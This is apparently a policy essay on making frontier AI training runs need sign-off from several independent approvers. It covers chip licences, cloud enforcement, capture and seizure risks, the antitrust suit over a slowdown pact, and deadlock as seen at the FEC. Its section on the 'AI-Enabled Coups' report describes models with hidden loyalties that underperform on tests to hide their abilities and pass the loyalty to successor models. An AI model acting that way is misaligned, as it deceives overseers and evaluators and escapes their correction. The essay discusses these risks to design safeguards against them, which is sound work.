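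Chipmakers have already restricted what customers can do with their chips. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip features, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). In 2021 Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards, then accidentally removed the limit from one of them by releasing a test version of its driver. Petrie warns that a single flawed firmware release with a valid signature could likewise remove the restrictions on every chip that still accepts it.

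### The Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a law on the subject is the American Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. A House committee passed it in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

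The Chip Security Act concerns where chips are, not what they compute. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that are exported or that change hands abroad. The department could choose on-site audits instead of a mechanism inside the chip. The act would not affect an American company training a model in Texas, and it would not make chips check for approvers' signatures.

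The Chip Security Act could still help make licences possible, because a chip has to prove its identity before it can report its location, and a licence depends on the same proof. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would also have the department study further safeguards against misuse.

The dispute over feasibility is a reason for caution about relying on the industry's public statements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could of course meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing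 in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

### Limits of control through chips

Chips already in data centres do not have these circuits. A firmware update could make some of them require a licence, if their owners installed it, but the rest would keep working without one. This problem should shrink over time, because companies have to keep buying new chips to stay at the frontier. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile for the same reason.

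Better algorithms would weaken any fixed compute threshold, as in the earlier example of a 30% saving, so the approvers would have to keep lowering it. Distributed training, which spreads a run over distant sites, would make the run harder for inspectors and cloud providers to notice. It would do less to defeat a licence inside each chip, which applies wherever the chip is. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier.

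The hardest problem is identifying successor training. A chip can count operations, and a guarantee processor might recognise a large training run, but neither can establish whether people or an AI model designed the run. When Cedar-2 writes code, the chips perform the same kind of calculation whether the code is for a customer's website or for Cedar-3. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with software flaws, since a device cannot tell whether someone is looking for them to repair or exploit them.

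The same difficulty affects a safeguard they propose for chip owners. Under their "baseline" rules, chips could always run certain approved models, even without a licence, so that whoever issues licences could not shut down ordinary business. If Cedar-2 were on the approved list, it could keep helping to design its successor while the approvers refused to let training start.

Chips could enforce the compute ceiling and the expiry date in an approval record, but not the rule about which tasks the company may leave to AI. People with access to the company's logs would have to check whether the company follows that rule.

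### What could work in 2027

For rented chips, a government could require cloud providers to refuse any job above a compute threshold unless it has enough valid signatures. The approvers would need an agreed format for recording approvals, and the providers would need a shared record of each customer's chip-hours. Neither requires new hardware. Without a law, a developer and its provider could write the same condition into their contract, although they could also agree to remove it.

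For data centres that a company owns, the approvers would have to rely on the scheduler check, the log that outsiders can read, and inspections. Inspectors could check the fingerprint of the running code against the signed record, and the site's electricity use against the jobs in the log. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for requiring only "periodic" audits, because a company that knows the date can hide things beforehand. For the same reason, inspectors of training runs should arrive unannounced.

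None of this would physically prevent a company from starting an unapproved run on its own chips. But Cedar-3's pretraining would take 58 days, so inspectors who visited at least weekly and recognised the run on their first visit after it started would find it at most about an eighth complete. They would then need a court or regulator with the power to order the company to stop.

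## Capture, seizure and collusion

A court order to stop a training run works only if a judge is free to issue it and someone is willing to enforce it. A person who wanted control of the next model could bypass the cryptography by pressuring the approvers, replacing them over several years, or sending soldiers to the data centre.

### What a leader could gain

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why someone might attempt capture or seizure. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom may refuse an order. Advanced AI could remove this check by letting a leader replace them with systems that obey one person.

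This could begin inside an AI company. In one scenario, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Management rejects stricter ethical limits because they would harm productivity. The chief executive can then tell the system to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, an instruction that may be legal.

Hidden loyalties are the part of the threat most directly relevant to successor training. A secretly loyal model would appear to serve its users while working for someone else, and it could do badly in tests to hide its abilities. It could also pass the loyalty on to the model it helps to build, and so on through later generations until one of them is running military equipment, without anyone except the chief executive needing to know.

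A few executives or officials might also keep the strongest models for themselves. They would then have better hacking tools, weapons designs and political advice than anyone trying to stop them.

All of this assumes AI far more capable than what existed when the report came out in April 2025. The authors thought it would have been very difficult then to give a prominent model a secret loyalty unnoticed, because doing so took so much technical work. That protection weakens as AI does more of the research. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but the authors describe this deception as basic and easy to discover, and they accept that detection may improve too. The report argues carefully about a possible future, but there is little direct evidence so far.

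### What the coups report recommends

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to obey the law and to refuse to help insert secret loyalties. They also want several people to review all the code used in development, different teams to control different stages, security to hold even against senior executives, and outside auditors to look for secret loyalties.

Several of the report's measures come close to joint approval of training, though it does not propose that a set number of independent parties vote on each run. Access to models without safety guardrails could require permission from more than one person. Contracts could let a company and a government each veto particularly dangerous projects, and regulation could require approval before certain dangerous developments. For large groups of autonomous weapons, the report suggests that several people should have to approve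 an order before it takes effect. It supports dividing authority, but leaves open who should vote on a training run and how many votes should be needed.

They also warn against merging frontier development into one national project, which would be a single point of failure. The developer and its regulator might then answer to the same official, who would control two of the five approvers from the start.

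### A chief executive acting alone

A chief executive who controls the developer's safety committee still needs two outsiders' votes under the simple 3-of-5 rule. If cloud providers check signatures, a company without those votes could start a training run only on its own chips, where weekly inspections should expose the run fairly early.

A hidden loyalty inside an approved run is much harder to catch, because a matching fingerprint doesn't reveal a loyalty that was already in the data the company submitted. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want auditors to see the model's internals, its training data, the code that produced the data and the history of changes to that code. This access may still not be enough if the developer's AI is better at hiding a loyalty than the auditors' AI is at finding one, so they also want developers to share their best research models with auditors.

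The most useful vote for guarding against hidden loyalties comes after a new model is trained and before it starts work on its successors. Refusing a suspect model then prevents it from shaping the next one. A model with hidden loyalties that passes could help to corrupt every later generation, and the approvers might rely on tests that it had helped to write.

Votes on training cannot stop a chief executive from misusing a model that already exists. Small amounts of further training can also change a model's behaviour, and engineers do such training too often for outsiders to vote each time. For the most dangerous existing models, the company could require several signatures before anyone accessed a version without guardrails.

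### A government that can command the approvers

Governments already put pressure on AI companies. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it* reports that the US government cancelled a contract after Anthropic refused to remove safeguards on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI took up the contract. The Department of War then threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. The case shows that a company can resist a government, but also that the government can soon replace it. A joint approval rule should name its approvers in advance, so that a government cannot as easily replace one that refuses.

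Courts can also order people to surrender keys. In 2013 the FBI obtained an order for the private encryption key of Lavabit, an email service that Edward Snowden had used. Its founder, Ladar Levison, first supplied the key on paper in tiny print. Facing a fine of $5,000 a day, he handed over a usable copy and closed the service. A gag order kept him from telling his customers why.

If the developer, the regulator, the auditor and the rival laboratory are all American, one government can give orders to four of the five approvers, when only three approvals are needed. To prevent forced approvals, no government should have power over as many approvers as the rule requires. Under a 3-of-5 rule, this means at most two approvers in any country, so the five must be spread across at least three countries.

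Spreading the approvers across countries works because an American order does not directly bind a Canadian auditor. The US government would have to ask Canada for help, which takes time, gives Canadian courts a chance to refuse, and is hard to keep secret. Both the approver and the companies it depends on have to be foreign. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American technology companies must hand over data they control even if they store it abroad, so an auditor would gain little by keeping its key on an American company's server in Switzerland.

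The limit of two approvers per country also stops any one government from forcing a refusal, since blocking a 3-of-5 vote takes three approvers. Under a 4-of-5 rule, however, any government with two approvers in its country could block a training run. The developer's own government can already ban training by law, but a foreign government might value this veto.

Governments can also pressure people outside their jurisdiction. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, none of them American. Sanctions make it harder to refuse a government's demands, but they are a weaker tool than a court order backed by the threat of prison.

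The approvers best able to resist American pressure would probably be in the countries to which the United States would least want to show its laboratories' code. If foreign approvers refused, the developer's government could change the law so that their votes no longer counted. Joint approval could not prevent this, but the government would have to act openly.

### Taking the computers by force

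Whoever physically controls a data centre can ignore the votes. Soldiers could force an administrator to switch off the scheduler's check, and the chips would then run whatever job they received.

Making a seized weapon useless was also the hardest of Wiesner's aims for nuclear locks. Chips that needed a new licence every week would come closer to making seized hardware useless for training, because they would stop working within days if at least three of the five approvers were abroad and refused to sign. No such chips are in use, however, and the intruders could still copy the company's finished models to ordinary chips.

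A public refusal might still help. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which argues that military coups succeed by convincing every soldier that the others have accepted the new leaders. A minority can win this way if nobody visibly resists. Approvers who announced within hours that they had not authorised a run would make it harder for the intruders to pretend that everyone had agreed. They should arrange in advance how to announce this, since the intruders might control the company's website and its staff's phones.

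### Capture over several years

A government can also gain the same control gradually and legally. Davidson describes heads of state who fill courts and legislatures with loyalists until no check on their power remains. His main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He thinks mature democracies resist military coups well but have recently looked less robust against gradual takeovers.

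Long, staggered terms slow capture through appointments. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, so a new president must wait about seven years to appoint a majority unless some governors leave early. But if one government appointed the boards of three approvers on the same timetable, it would gain a majority on all three at about the same time. Different institutions, ideally in different countries, should therefore appoint the boards.

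Budgets can be used to influence an approver faster than appointments can, because a legislature can cut an agency's budget within a year. Funding approvers several years ahead would give them time to refuse an unpopular training run and look for other support.

Published votes and reasons could expose a captured approver, but with about three major votes per model, it might take years to tell a captured approver from a lenient one. Applications with planted flaws, suggested earlier as a test of approvers' care, would give quicker evidence. The rule would not stop a government that kept winning elections from gradually capturing approvers through lawful appointments.

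### Rivals who approve each other's runs

Rival laboratories don't need a written agreement to go easy on each other in the hope of the same treatment later, because each can see how the other voted.

A developer with its own committee and a rival on its side needs only one more vote under the simple 3-of-5 rule. If the chance of capturing each outsider is 10%, as assumed earlier, the rival's support raises the risk of capture from 5.2% to 27%. Requiring approval from the committee and three of the four outsiders would reduce the risk from 27% to 2.8%.

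Choosing the rival by lottery for each application would make it harder to return favours, but with so few frontier laboratories, the same ones would keep judging each other's applications. It would be safer for rivals' experts to submit evidence and for someone else to vote.

The rule itself offers no protection if all five approvers collude. If they agreed to pass everything, their signatures would be valid and the training would go ahead. A whistleblower might speak up, and the approval records would help investigators later.

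### The lawsuit over slowing down

Rivals can also collude to slow AI development. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to such a slowdown and that it makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

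The case rests on executives' public statements. Amodei published his call to pace the frontier on September 12, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint contains no internal documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, but they object to the companies deciding together to do so.

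Amodei had written in the September essay that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support", as quoted by The Indian Express. He asked the government to mediate or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present these statements as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

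None of the four companies immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused the separation (Mathur-Ashton, November 16, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). These procedural arguments do not address whether the companies made an agreement. The closest thing to a public defence came before the suit, when Lehane said the three companies needed no waiver to talk about safety (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

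The public statements look fairly weak as proof of a pact, because agreeing that an industry should slow down is different from promising to delay a particular model. The private talks could matter more. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* cites a report that the three companies were working on a standards body. If they agreed to limit their pace there, that agreement would be easier to prove.

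### Competition law in America and Europe

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

The law firm Vinson & Elkins expects the rule of reason to allow joint safety tests and the sharing of information about threats, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026). But it considers the rule a fragile defence for a pact to slow down, because an agreement between rivals to produce less is close to the core of what antitrust law forbids. Such a pact may be illegal even if the companies mean well. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because,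 the society said, low bids would lead to dangerous work. The court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union explicitly prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. Restricting technical development was enough to break the law, even though the carmakers had not fixed prices.

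The carmakers' agreement held back a technology that protected the public, whereas AI laboratories would claim that slowing down protects the public. Article 101 exempts some beneficial agreements, but the companies would have to show that theirs improved production or promoted progress, that consumers got a fair share of the benefit, that a milder restriction would not have achieved the same benefit, and that enough competition remained. A short, verified delay tied to a specific safety test would have a better chance of exemption than an open-ended promise to go slower.

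### What government authorisation would change

The form of the authorisation affects how much protection it gives. The US Department of Justice can review a proposed collaboration and state whether it intends to sue, but its letter would not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing. General guidance would not stop them either. The main model for such guidance is a 2014 statement by the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that this statement does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

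Only Congress could give the companies an antitrust exemption that also bound private plaintiffs. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq, while Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. Kanter's point is reasonable for joint tests but does not settle the harder question of whether companies may agree to slow development. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that antitrust law might prevent even a coordinated and verified pause. The White House Accord gives its signatories no immunity.

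A law that required approval before training would be safer than an antitrust waiver for private talks between rivals, because rivals have not agreed to anything when a public agency refuses a training run. In Europe, too, companies can defend their conduct by showing that the law required it, but not by showing that a government encouraged it.

A rival laboratory with a vote could use it to block competitors, even inside a public body. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled on a North Carolina licensing board, made up mostly of practising dentists, that had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The court held that a state board controlled by active competitors has antitrust immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The ruling concerned state boards, not federal ones, but the case shows how an approval body run by incumbents can shut out newcomers. A public official should therefore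 have to review any refusal that depends on a rival's vote.

### A prize worth capturing

Critics object more broadly that a power to approve training would attract the people it is meant to restrain. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, wrote that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece hostile to Amodei, compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that makers of cheaper generic drugs could never enter the market.

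The best reply to the concern that joint approval would create a target for capture is that one already exists. A chief executive can start training a successor AI without anyone else's consent, so anyone who controls the executive controls the decision. Under joint approval, they would also have to win over outsiders who answer to different employers and governments. The approvers could permit or refuse a training run, but they could not order a company to train a model, choose whom the model obeys, or use it themselves. Someone planning a coup would gain little from capturing the approvers unless they also controlled the developer.

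A narrow mandate would make the approvers less attractive to capture. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) reports that Amodei's June proposal would let the government block models only over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The proposal would also include safeguards against political favouritism. Similar limits on joint approval would stop an approver from rejecting a training run over the company's politics or prices.

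This reply is strongest when someone wants to get a dangerous model approved. It is weaker when an established company wants to keep competitors out, because the company gains whenever a competitor is refused and can more easily afford to apply. A high compute threshold would spare most newcomers the cost of applying, but not the few that grew large enough to challenge the leading companies.

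## Deadlock and vetoes used against competitors

A training run cannot start without enough approvals, whatever the reason they are missing. An approver may believe the run is unsafe. It may have reached no decision, perhaps because half its board seats are empty or because, like the cryptographers' trustee, it has lost its key. It may be holding out for a concession, such as early access to the model, or it may want to slow a competitor.

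Outsiders will find these motives hard to tell apart, because an approver with a bad motive can usually find a respectable reason to object. How the approver behaves afterward is a better clue. An honest approver can name the evidence that would change its mind, and it approves when that evidence arrives. An approver that wants a concession asks for things that have little to do with safety. One that wants to hurt a competitor keeps finding new objections as the developer answers the old ones, though this is not proof of a bad motive, since honest approvers also discover new problems as they learn more about a model.

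### The tragedy of the anticommons

In the 1990s many Moscow shops stood empty while kiosks on the street in front of them were full of goods. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (Heller 1998) attributes this to the number of people who could block the use of a shop. Heller called the problem an anticommons, in which a resource goes underused because many people can exclude others from it. This is the reverse of a commons, such as a shared pasture, which many people can use and tend to overuse because none can exclude the others.

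Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, turned this idea into a simple model. Drivers can park in a vacant lot beside a village, or find plenty of space a mile away. The more cars there are in the lot, the less each driver gains by parking there. If *Q* cars use it, a driver will pay at most

*P* = *a* − *bQ*,

where *a* and *b* are constants. With free entry, drivers keep coming until *Q* = *a*/*b*, when the lot is so crowded that it is no better than the distant one.

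Now suppose that *n* owners each sell a ticket of a different colour, and a driver needs all *n* tickets. Each owner sets its own price *p* to earn as much as possible, without consulting the others. A higher price brings in more per ticket but drives some cars away. The two effects balance when *p* equals the gap between *a* and the total price of the tickets:

*p* = *a* − *np*, so *p* = *a*/(*n* + 1).

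With *n* owners, the number of cars is then 1/(*n* + 1) of the number under free entry. If free entry would bring 60 cars, one owner would admit 30, two owners 20 and five owners 10.

In this model 30 cars is the best number, because at 60 crowding destroys all of the lot's value. Five owners cut use to 10 cars, a third of the best level, and together earn 56% of what a single owner would. The loss arises because an owner that raises its price considers its own lost sales but not the other owners'.

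*The Tragedy of the Anticommons in Knowledge* (2015) calls the model incorrect and disputes the suggestion that a single owner is the best remedy when the resource is knowledge. The formula does follow from its assumptions, though, so its relevance here depends on how many of them hold for approvers of AI training.

The owners in the model charge money. Approvers presumably could not, so the model gives no reason to expect that a five-approver rule would let through only one training run in six. But an approver can ask for other things, such as another month of tests or a look at a competitor's methods. If each of five approvers asks for another month of tests, each weighs the value of its own test against one month of delay, while the developer may have to wait five months. This part of the model applies even when every approver is honest.

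The model also assumes that every owner must consent, which is true of joint approval only when the approvers must be unanimous. If any three of five approvers are enough, a developer that finds one approver's demands excessive can turn to another, which should keep demands modest. If one particular approver's consent is mandatory, the developer has no such alternative, and that approver can ask for much more.

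Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that officials who issue permits may not be trying to maximise revenue, and that the law may let them refuse only with cause. They also warn that compensation may not sway a "genuine zealot", so the bargains that could solve the problem for a parking lot may not be available. Buchanan heard on a visit to Sardinia in 1999 about an investor who wanted to build a resort and needed permits from several agencies, including a tourist board and a wildlife agency. The story illustrates the problem but is poor evidence that the agencies were wrong. Buchanan and Yoon accept that environmental authorities have stopped harmful projects as well as useful ones, and approvers of AI training would exist partly to stop harmful projects.

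### Six members and four votes

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces American campaign finance law, has six seats, at most three of them held by one party, and its main decisions need four votes (Garrett, 2025, *Federal Election Commission*). This threshold has applied for half a century, and vacancies do not lower it. With four members in office, the commission therefore needs unanimity, and with three it can decide almost nothing.

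The commission's deadlock rate depends on what counts as a deadlock. *Supplemental Responses*, by Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, covers 451 enforcement cases that the commission discussed in closed session after April 1, 2019 and had closed by May 2023. In 64% of these cases, there was at least one vote in which neither side reached four. In 14%, this happened in every vote except the one to close the file.

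The same three commissioners, all Republicans, argue that both figures exaggerate the problem. Members sometimes propose a motion they expect to lose to put their view on record, and the easy cases never reach a closed session. If the count includes 168 cases that the commission settled by a single written ballot, the figures fall to 46.7% and 10.3%. Their argument is fair for the 64% figure, since a case can include one failed motion and still end in agreement. It is less reassuring about the cases in which nothing passed, because adding easy cases lowers the percentage but doesn't help the commission settle the hard ones.

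Moore (2025), in *The Positive Power of Three at the FEC*, cites a study by Ann Ravel, a former chair of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which found that partisan deadlocks rose from 2.9% of substantive votes in 2006 to 30% in 2016, although the threshold was four votes in both years. Moore, who wants stronger enforcement, attributes the change to three new Republican members who began voting as a bloc in 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC)* (2009) supports part of this account. It found that whenever members deadlocked, they split along party lines.

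A 3-of-5 rule should deadlock less often because it has no even split and no party seats. But Ravel's figures suggest that a rule can work for decades and then stop working when a few members change their habits. Approvers from two rival countries, or from opposing sides of the AI risk debate, could divide in the same way.

Empty seats have damaged the Federal Election Commission (FEC) more than split votes have. The FEC has lost its quorum four times: for about six months in 2008, nine months across 2019 and 2020, another six months in 2020, and continuously since May 1, 2025. *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (Broussard, 2026) calls the latest gap the longest in the commission's history. It began without a change in the law or anyone being outvoted: one Republican member left to work for the vice president, President Trump removed the Democratic chair (who disputes his right to do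 so), and another Republican resigned at the end of his term. A third Republican left in October 2025.

According to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026), the commission closed 180 cases in the 12 months before it lost its quorum and has resolved none since. Its backlog grew from 154 cases to 307 in a year. The lack of a quorum also hurts people who want to obey the law. When a Republican congresswoman asked whether she could use campaign funds for childcare while she voted, an official told her that the commission could not give an opinion.

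Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that by December 2026 nearly a third of the waiting cases were close to the five-year time limit. A Senate committee had just advanced two nominees, ten months after Trump named them, and their confirmation would restore the FEC's quorum. Greenwood's *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (2026) reports that former Republican commissioners had warned that Democrats could block the nominees "indefinitely" once they take over the Senate in January.

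### Hospitals that object to new hospitals

An established company can delay a competitor even without a vote on the competitor's approval. Certificate-of-need laws, which 35 American states had in 2020, require many healthcare providers to convince a state board that their services are needed before they open or expand substantially. States adopted these laws in the 1960s and 1970s to limit wasteful building, which hospitals had little reason to avoid because they could recover their costs plus a margin. Existing hospitals may file objections to a newcomer's application.

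The FTC's *Proposed Reforms to Rhode Island's Certificate of Need Process* (2025) sets out evidence that certificate-of-need laws add time, cost and uncertainty for anyone who wants to enter the market, and that existing providers can use the process to delay competitors or keep them out. In West Virginia and Vermont, the process helped competitors make illegal deals to prevent expansion and to divide up services and territories. The FTC also finds that the laws probably raise costs, and that repealing them seems unlikely to lower quality and may improve some kinds of care.

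The FTC exists to promote competition, and its letter summarises its own past advocacy without adding newer studies. Peer-reviewed research partly supports the letter. *Certificate of need laws* (Conover and Bailey, 2020) reviewed 90 articles and found that, on average, the laws increased health spending and deaths among the elderly but reduced deaths from heart surgery. Conover and Bailey estimate that the laws' costs somewhat exceed their benefits.

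In *Certificate-Of-Need Regulation and Healthcare Service Quality*, Fayissa, Alsaif and colleagues (2020) found that the survey scores health professionals gave nursing homes were about 18–24% lower in states with certificate-of-need laws. Those states may differ from others in other ways, and the researchers tried to correct for this with a statistical method called instrumental variables. The estimated size of the effect depends on how well that correction worked.

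Defenders of the laws say that they prevent expensive duplication and protect quality. Their best evidence is the heart surgery result. A plausible reason for it is that surgeons get more practice when a fixed number of patients is divided among fewer hospitals. Defenders also argue that protected hospitals can use their profits to treat poor patients, but the FTC cites a study that found no sign that they do.

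The evidence on hospital certificates of need is relevant here only to how established companies behave when the law lets them object. The case against those certificates doesn't extend to requiring approval for AI training, because a new hospital mostly threatens other hospitals' income, whereas a dangerous model could harm people who never use it.

### A rival laboratory's vote

In the five-approver example, the rival laboratory holds one of the five votes, so it can do more than object. It could gain a great deal by refusing, and even a short delay helps it more when the race is close. If two laboratories are three months apart, a refusal that lasts 45 days halves the leader's advantage, and one that lasts 90 days removes it.

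The harm a rival could do depends on the approval threshold. If, as before, each of the other four approvers withholds its vote 10% of the time, the rival's vote would decide about 5% of applications under a 3-of-5 rule, 29% under a 4-of-5 rule and 66% under unanimity. A high threshold might be safer, but it would also make a rival's seat much more useful for blocking competitors.

These figures cover only the vote. A rival with a seat could also raise objections, as hospitals do, that the other approvers feel bound to investigate, and it would see parts of the developer's plans. A rival that refused approval in bad faith would face some risk under competition law, but a court case could take years.

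A rival's experts could submit evidence without a vote, so giving the rival a vote mainly adds the power to delay. The fifth seat could instead go to a second auditor with separate funding.

### Developers outside the rule

A refusal slows only the companies that obey it. If the United States and a few allies adopted joint approval, a Chinese laboratory could keep training while an American one waited. A laboratory with a six-month lead would lose about 8% of that lead in a 15-day delay, and would end up more than a year behind after a deadlock as long as the FEC's.

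This arithmetic assumes that the progress of the laboratory outside the rule doesn't depend on the leader. If that laboratory relies partly on distilling or copying the leader's released models, delaying the leader will slow it down too. The leader can also use the delay for other work. The Straits Times reports that while Anthropic postponed its next training run, it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Approvers who refuse a run because the weights are easy to steal may be protecting the leader's advantage, since a thief could erase it in a day.

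Brief, justified refusals would therefore do little harm in international competition, but a long deadlock could do a lot. Developers will naturally stress the risk of a long deadlock. If approvers accepted "a foreign competitor is catching up" as a reason to approve training, developers would cite it in every application.

An approver from a country that has not adopted the rule would have the strongest motive to refuse, because its own laboratories could train freely in the meantime. It would be sensible to limit foreign seats to countries whose laboratories need the same approval. But that limit would make it harder to spread the approvers over at least three countries, which protects against a single government forcing their votes.

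### Reasons and deadlines

The rule could require any party that refuses approval to explain why in writing, using grounds listed in advance. Those grounds could come from the fields of the approval record, such as the compute ceiling and the safety case. Written reasons make a pretext easier to spot. However, a fixed list may omit a danger nobody foresaw, so it would need a ground for new risks, which would be the easiest to abuse.

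Giving reasons for a refusal can end up shielding it from review, as has happened at the FEC. When three members block a case that the commission's lawyers want to pursue, they must publish their reasons, and American courts came to defer to them. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that it could not review a refusal at all if those reasons included "prosecutorial discretion". Moore describes a later case in which the blocking members wrote 32 pages of legal analysis that a court could have reviewed, but prevented review by mentioning their discretion in the last sentence. The full appeals court agreed in October 2024 to rehear a case that relies on this doctrine. Approvers of AI training should not be able to prevent review of a refusal by citing "general safety concerns".

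Deadlines are one way to deal with inaction. If the US Federal Election Commission (FEC) has not acted on a complaint within 120 days, the complainant may ask a court to declare the delay unlawful. The court can give the commission 30 days to act. If the commission misses that deadline, the complainant may sue the alleged offender directly.

From 2018 one Democratic commissioner, Ellen Weintraub, used these deadlines to get around the deadlock. Only four members were serving at first, so her vote alone could prevent the commission from dismissing a complaint or defending itself in court. The commission then lost by default, and the complainant could pursue the case without it. Her votes left the commission undefended ten times, and six of the resulting lawsuits, including one that began as a complaint in 2014, were still pending in August 2024. The Republican members called the undefended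 cases a "scandalous spectacle". A former FEC lawyer called the tactic "a desperate cry for help" in The New York Times' *Democrats’ Improbable New F.E.C. Strategy*. The tactic ended in August 2022, when a new Democratic member voted to close the cases.

A deadline can move a stuck case to another forum, but slowly, and a member who prefers that forum can create a deadlock on purpose. Deadlines for AI training would have to be much shorter. They would also put pressure on careful reviewers, who might refuse a sound application because they had run out of time. A developer could add to that pressure by sending thousands of pages in the last week, so the clock should start only when the file is complete. An approver that finds something missing could stop the clock once, for no more than two weeks. Without such a limit, a hostile approver could delay the decision indefinitely by asking more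 questions.

### When time runs out

Who benefits from inaction depends on whether the default is to allow or block an activity. American law uses both defaults. Companies planning a large merger may usually complete it if the authorities have not tried to stop them by the end of a waiting period, while a drug company may not sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it.

Default approval protects the developer from slow or empty offices, but it also gives anyone who wants faster AI development a reason to keep them that way. A government could leave the regulator without a head and cut the auditor's budget, so that every application passes without a vote. Critics of the Federal Election Commission say candidates and donors have already noticed that alleged offenders face no penalty when the commission fails to act.

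If training is refused by default, a vacancy among the approvers delays the companies that want to train, so they and their political allies would have good reason to get the seats filled. But anyone who wants to stop AI development, or to hurt one company, can do so by keeping the approvers from meeting.

Default refusal is still the better choice for starting a run, for the same reason that a single approver should be able to pause one: a late start is easier to put right than a bad one. Each approver should have a named alternate who takes over when it misses a deadline. Members should also stay in office until a successor arrives, as FEC members may. (That did not save the FEC's quorum, because most of those who left had resigned.)

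### Changing who reviews

If a rival laboratory keeps its seat, it could recuse itself when a direct competitor applies. But nearly all frontier laboratories compete with each other, so the rival would hardly ever vote. Under a fixed threshold, recusal also has the same effect as refusal, because the developer still needs three approvals and has one fewer approver to ask. An alternate would therefore have to take the seat each time.

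Giving the rival an advisory role avoids this. It could have 14 days to comment, and the approvers would have to answer only comments that addressed the listed grounds. The rival might then send less experienced people, since it could no longer insist on an answer. A short comment period also limits the delays that hospitals cause. Rhode Island's governor proposed similar limits in 2025 on what competitors could do to delay a project the state had already approved.

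Another option is to draw the technical reviewers at random from a list. Nobody would know in advance whom to pressure or reward, and a reviewer who wanted a concession could not count on seeing the same developer again. But few people are qualified, and the draw might exclude the person who knows the developer's last model best, which would weaken the review when the new model depends on the old one.

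### Appeals, penalties and emergencies

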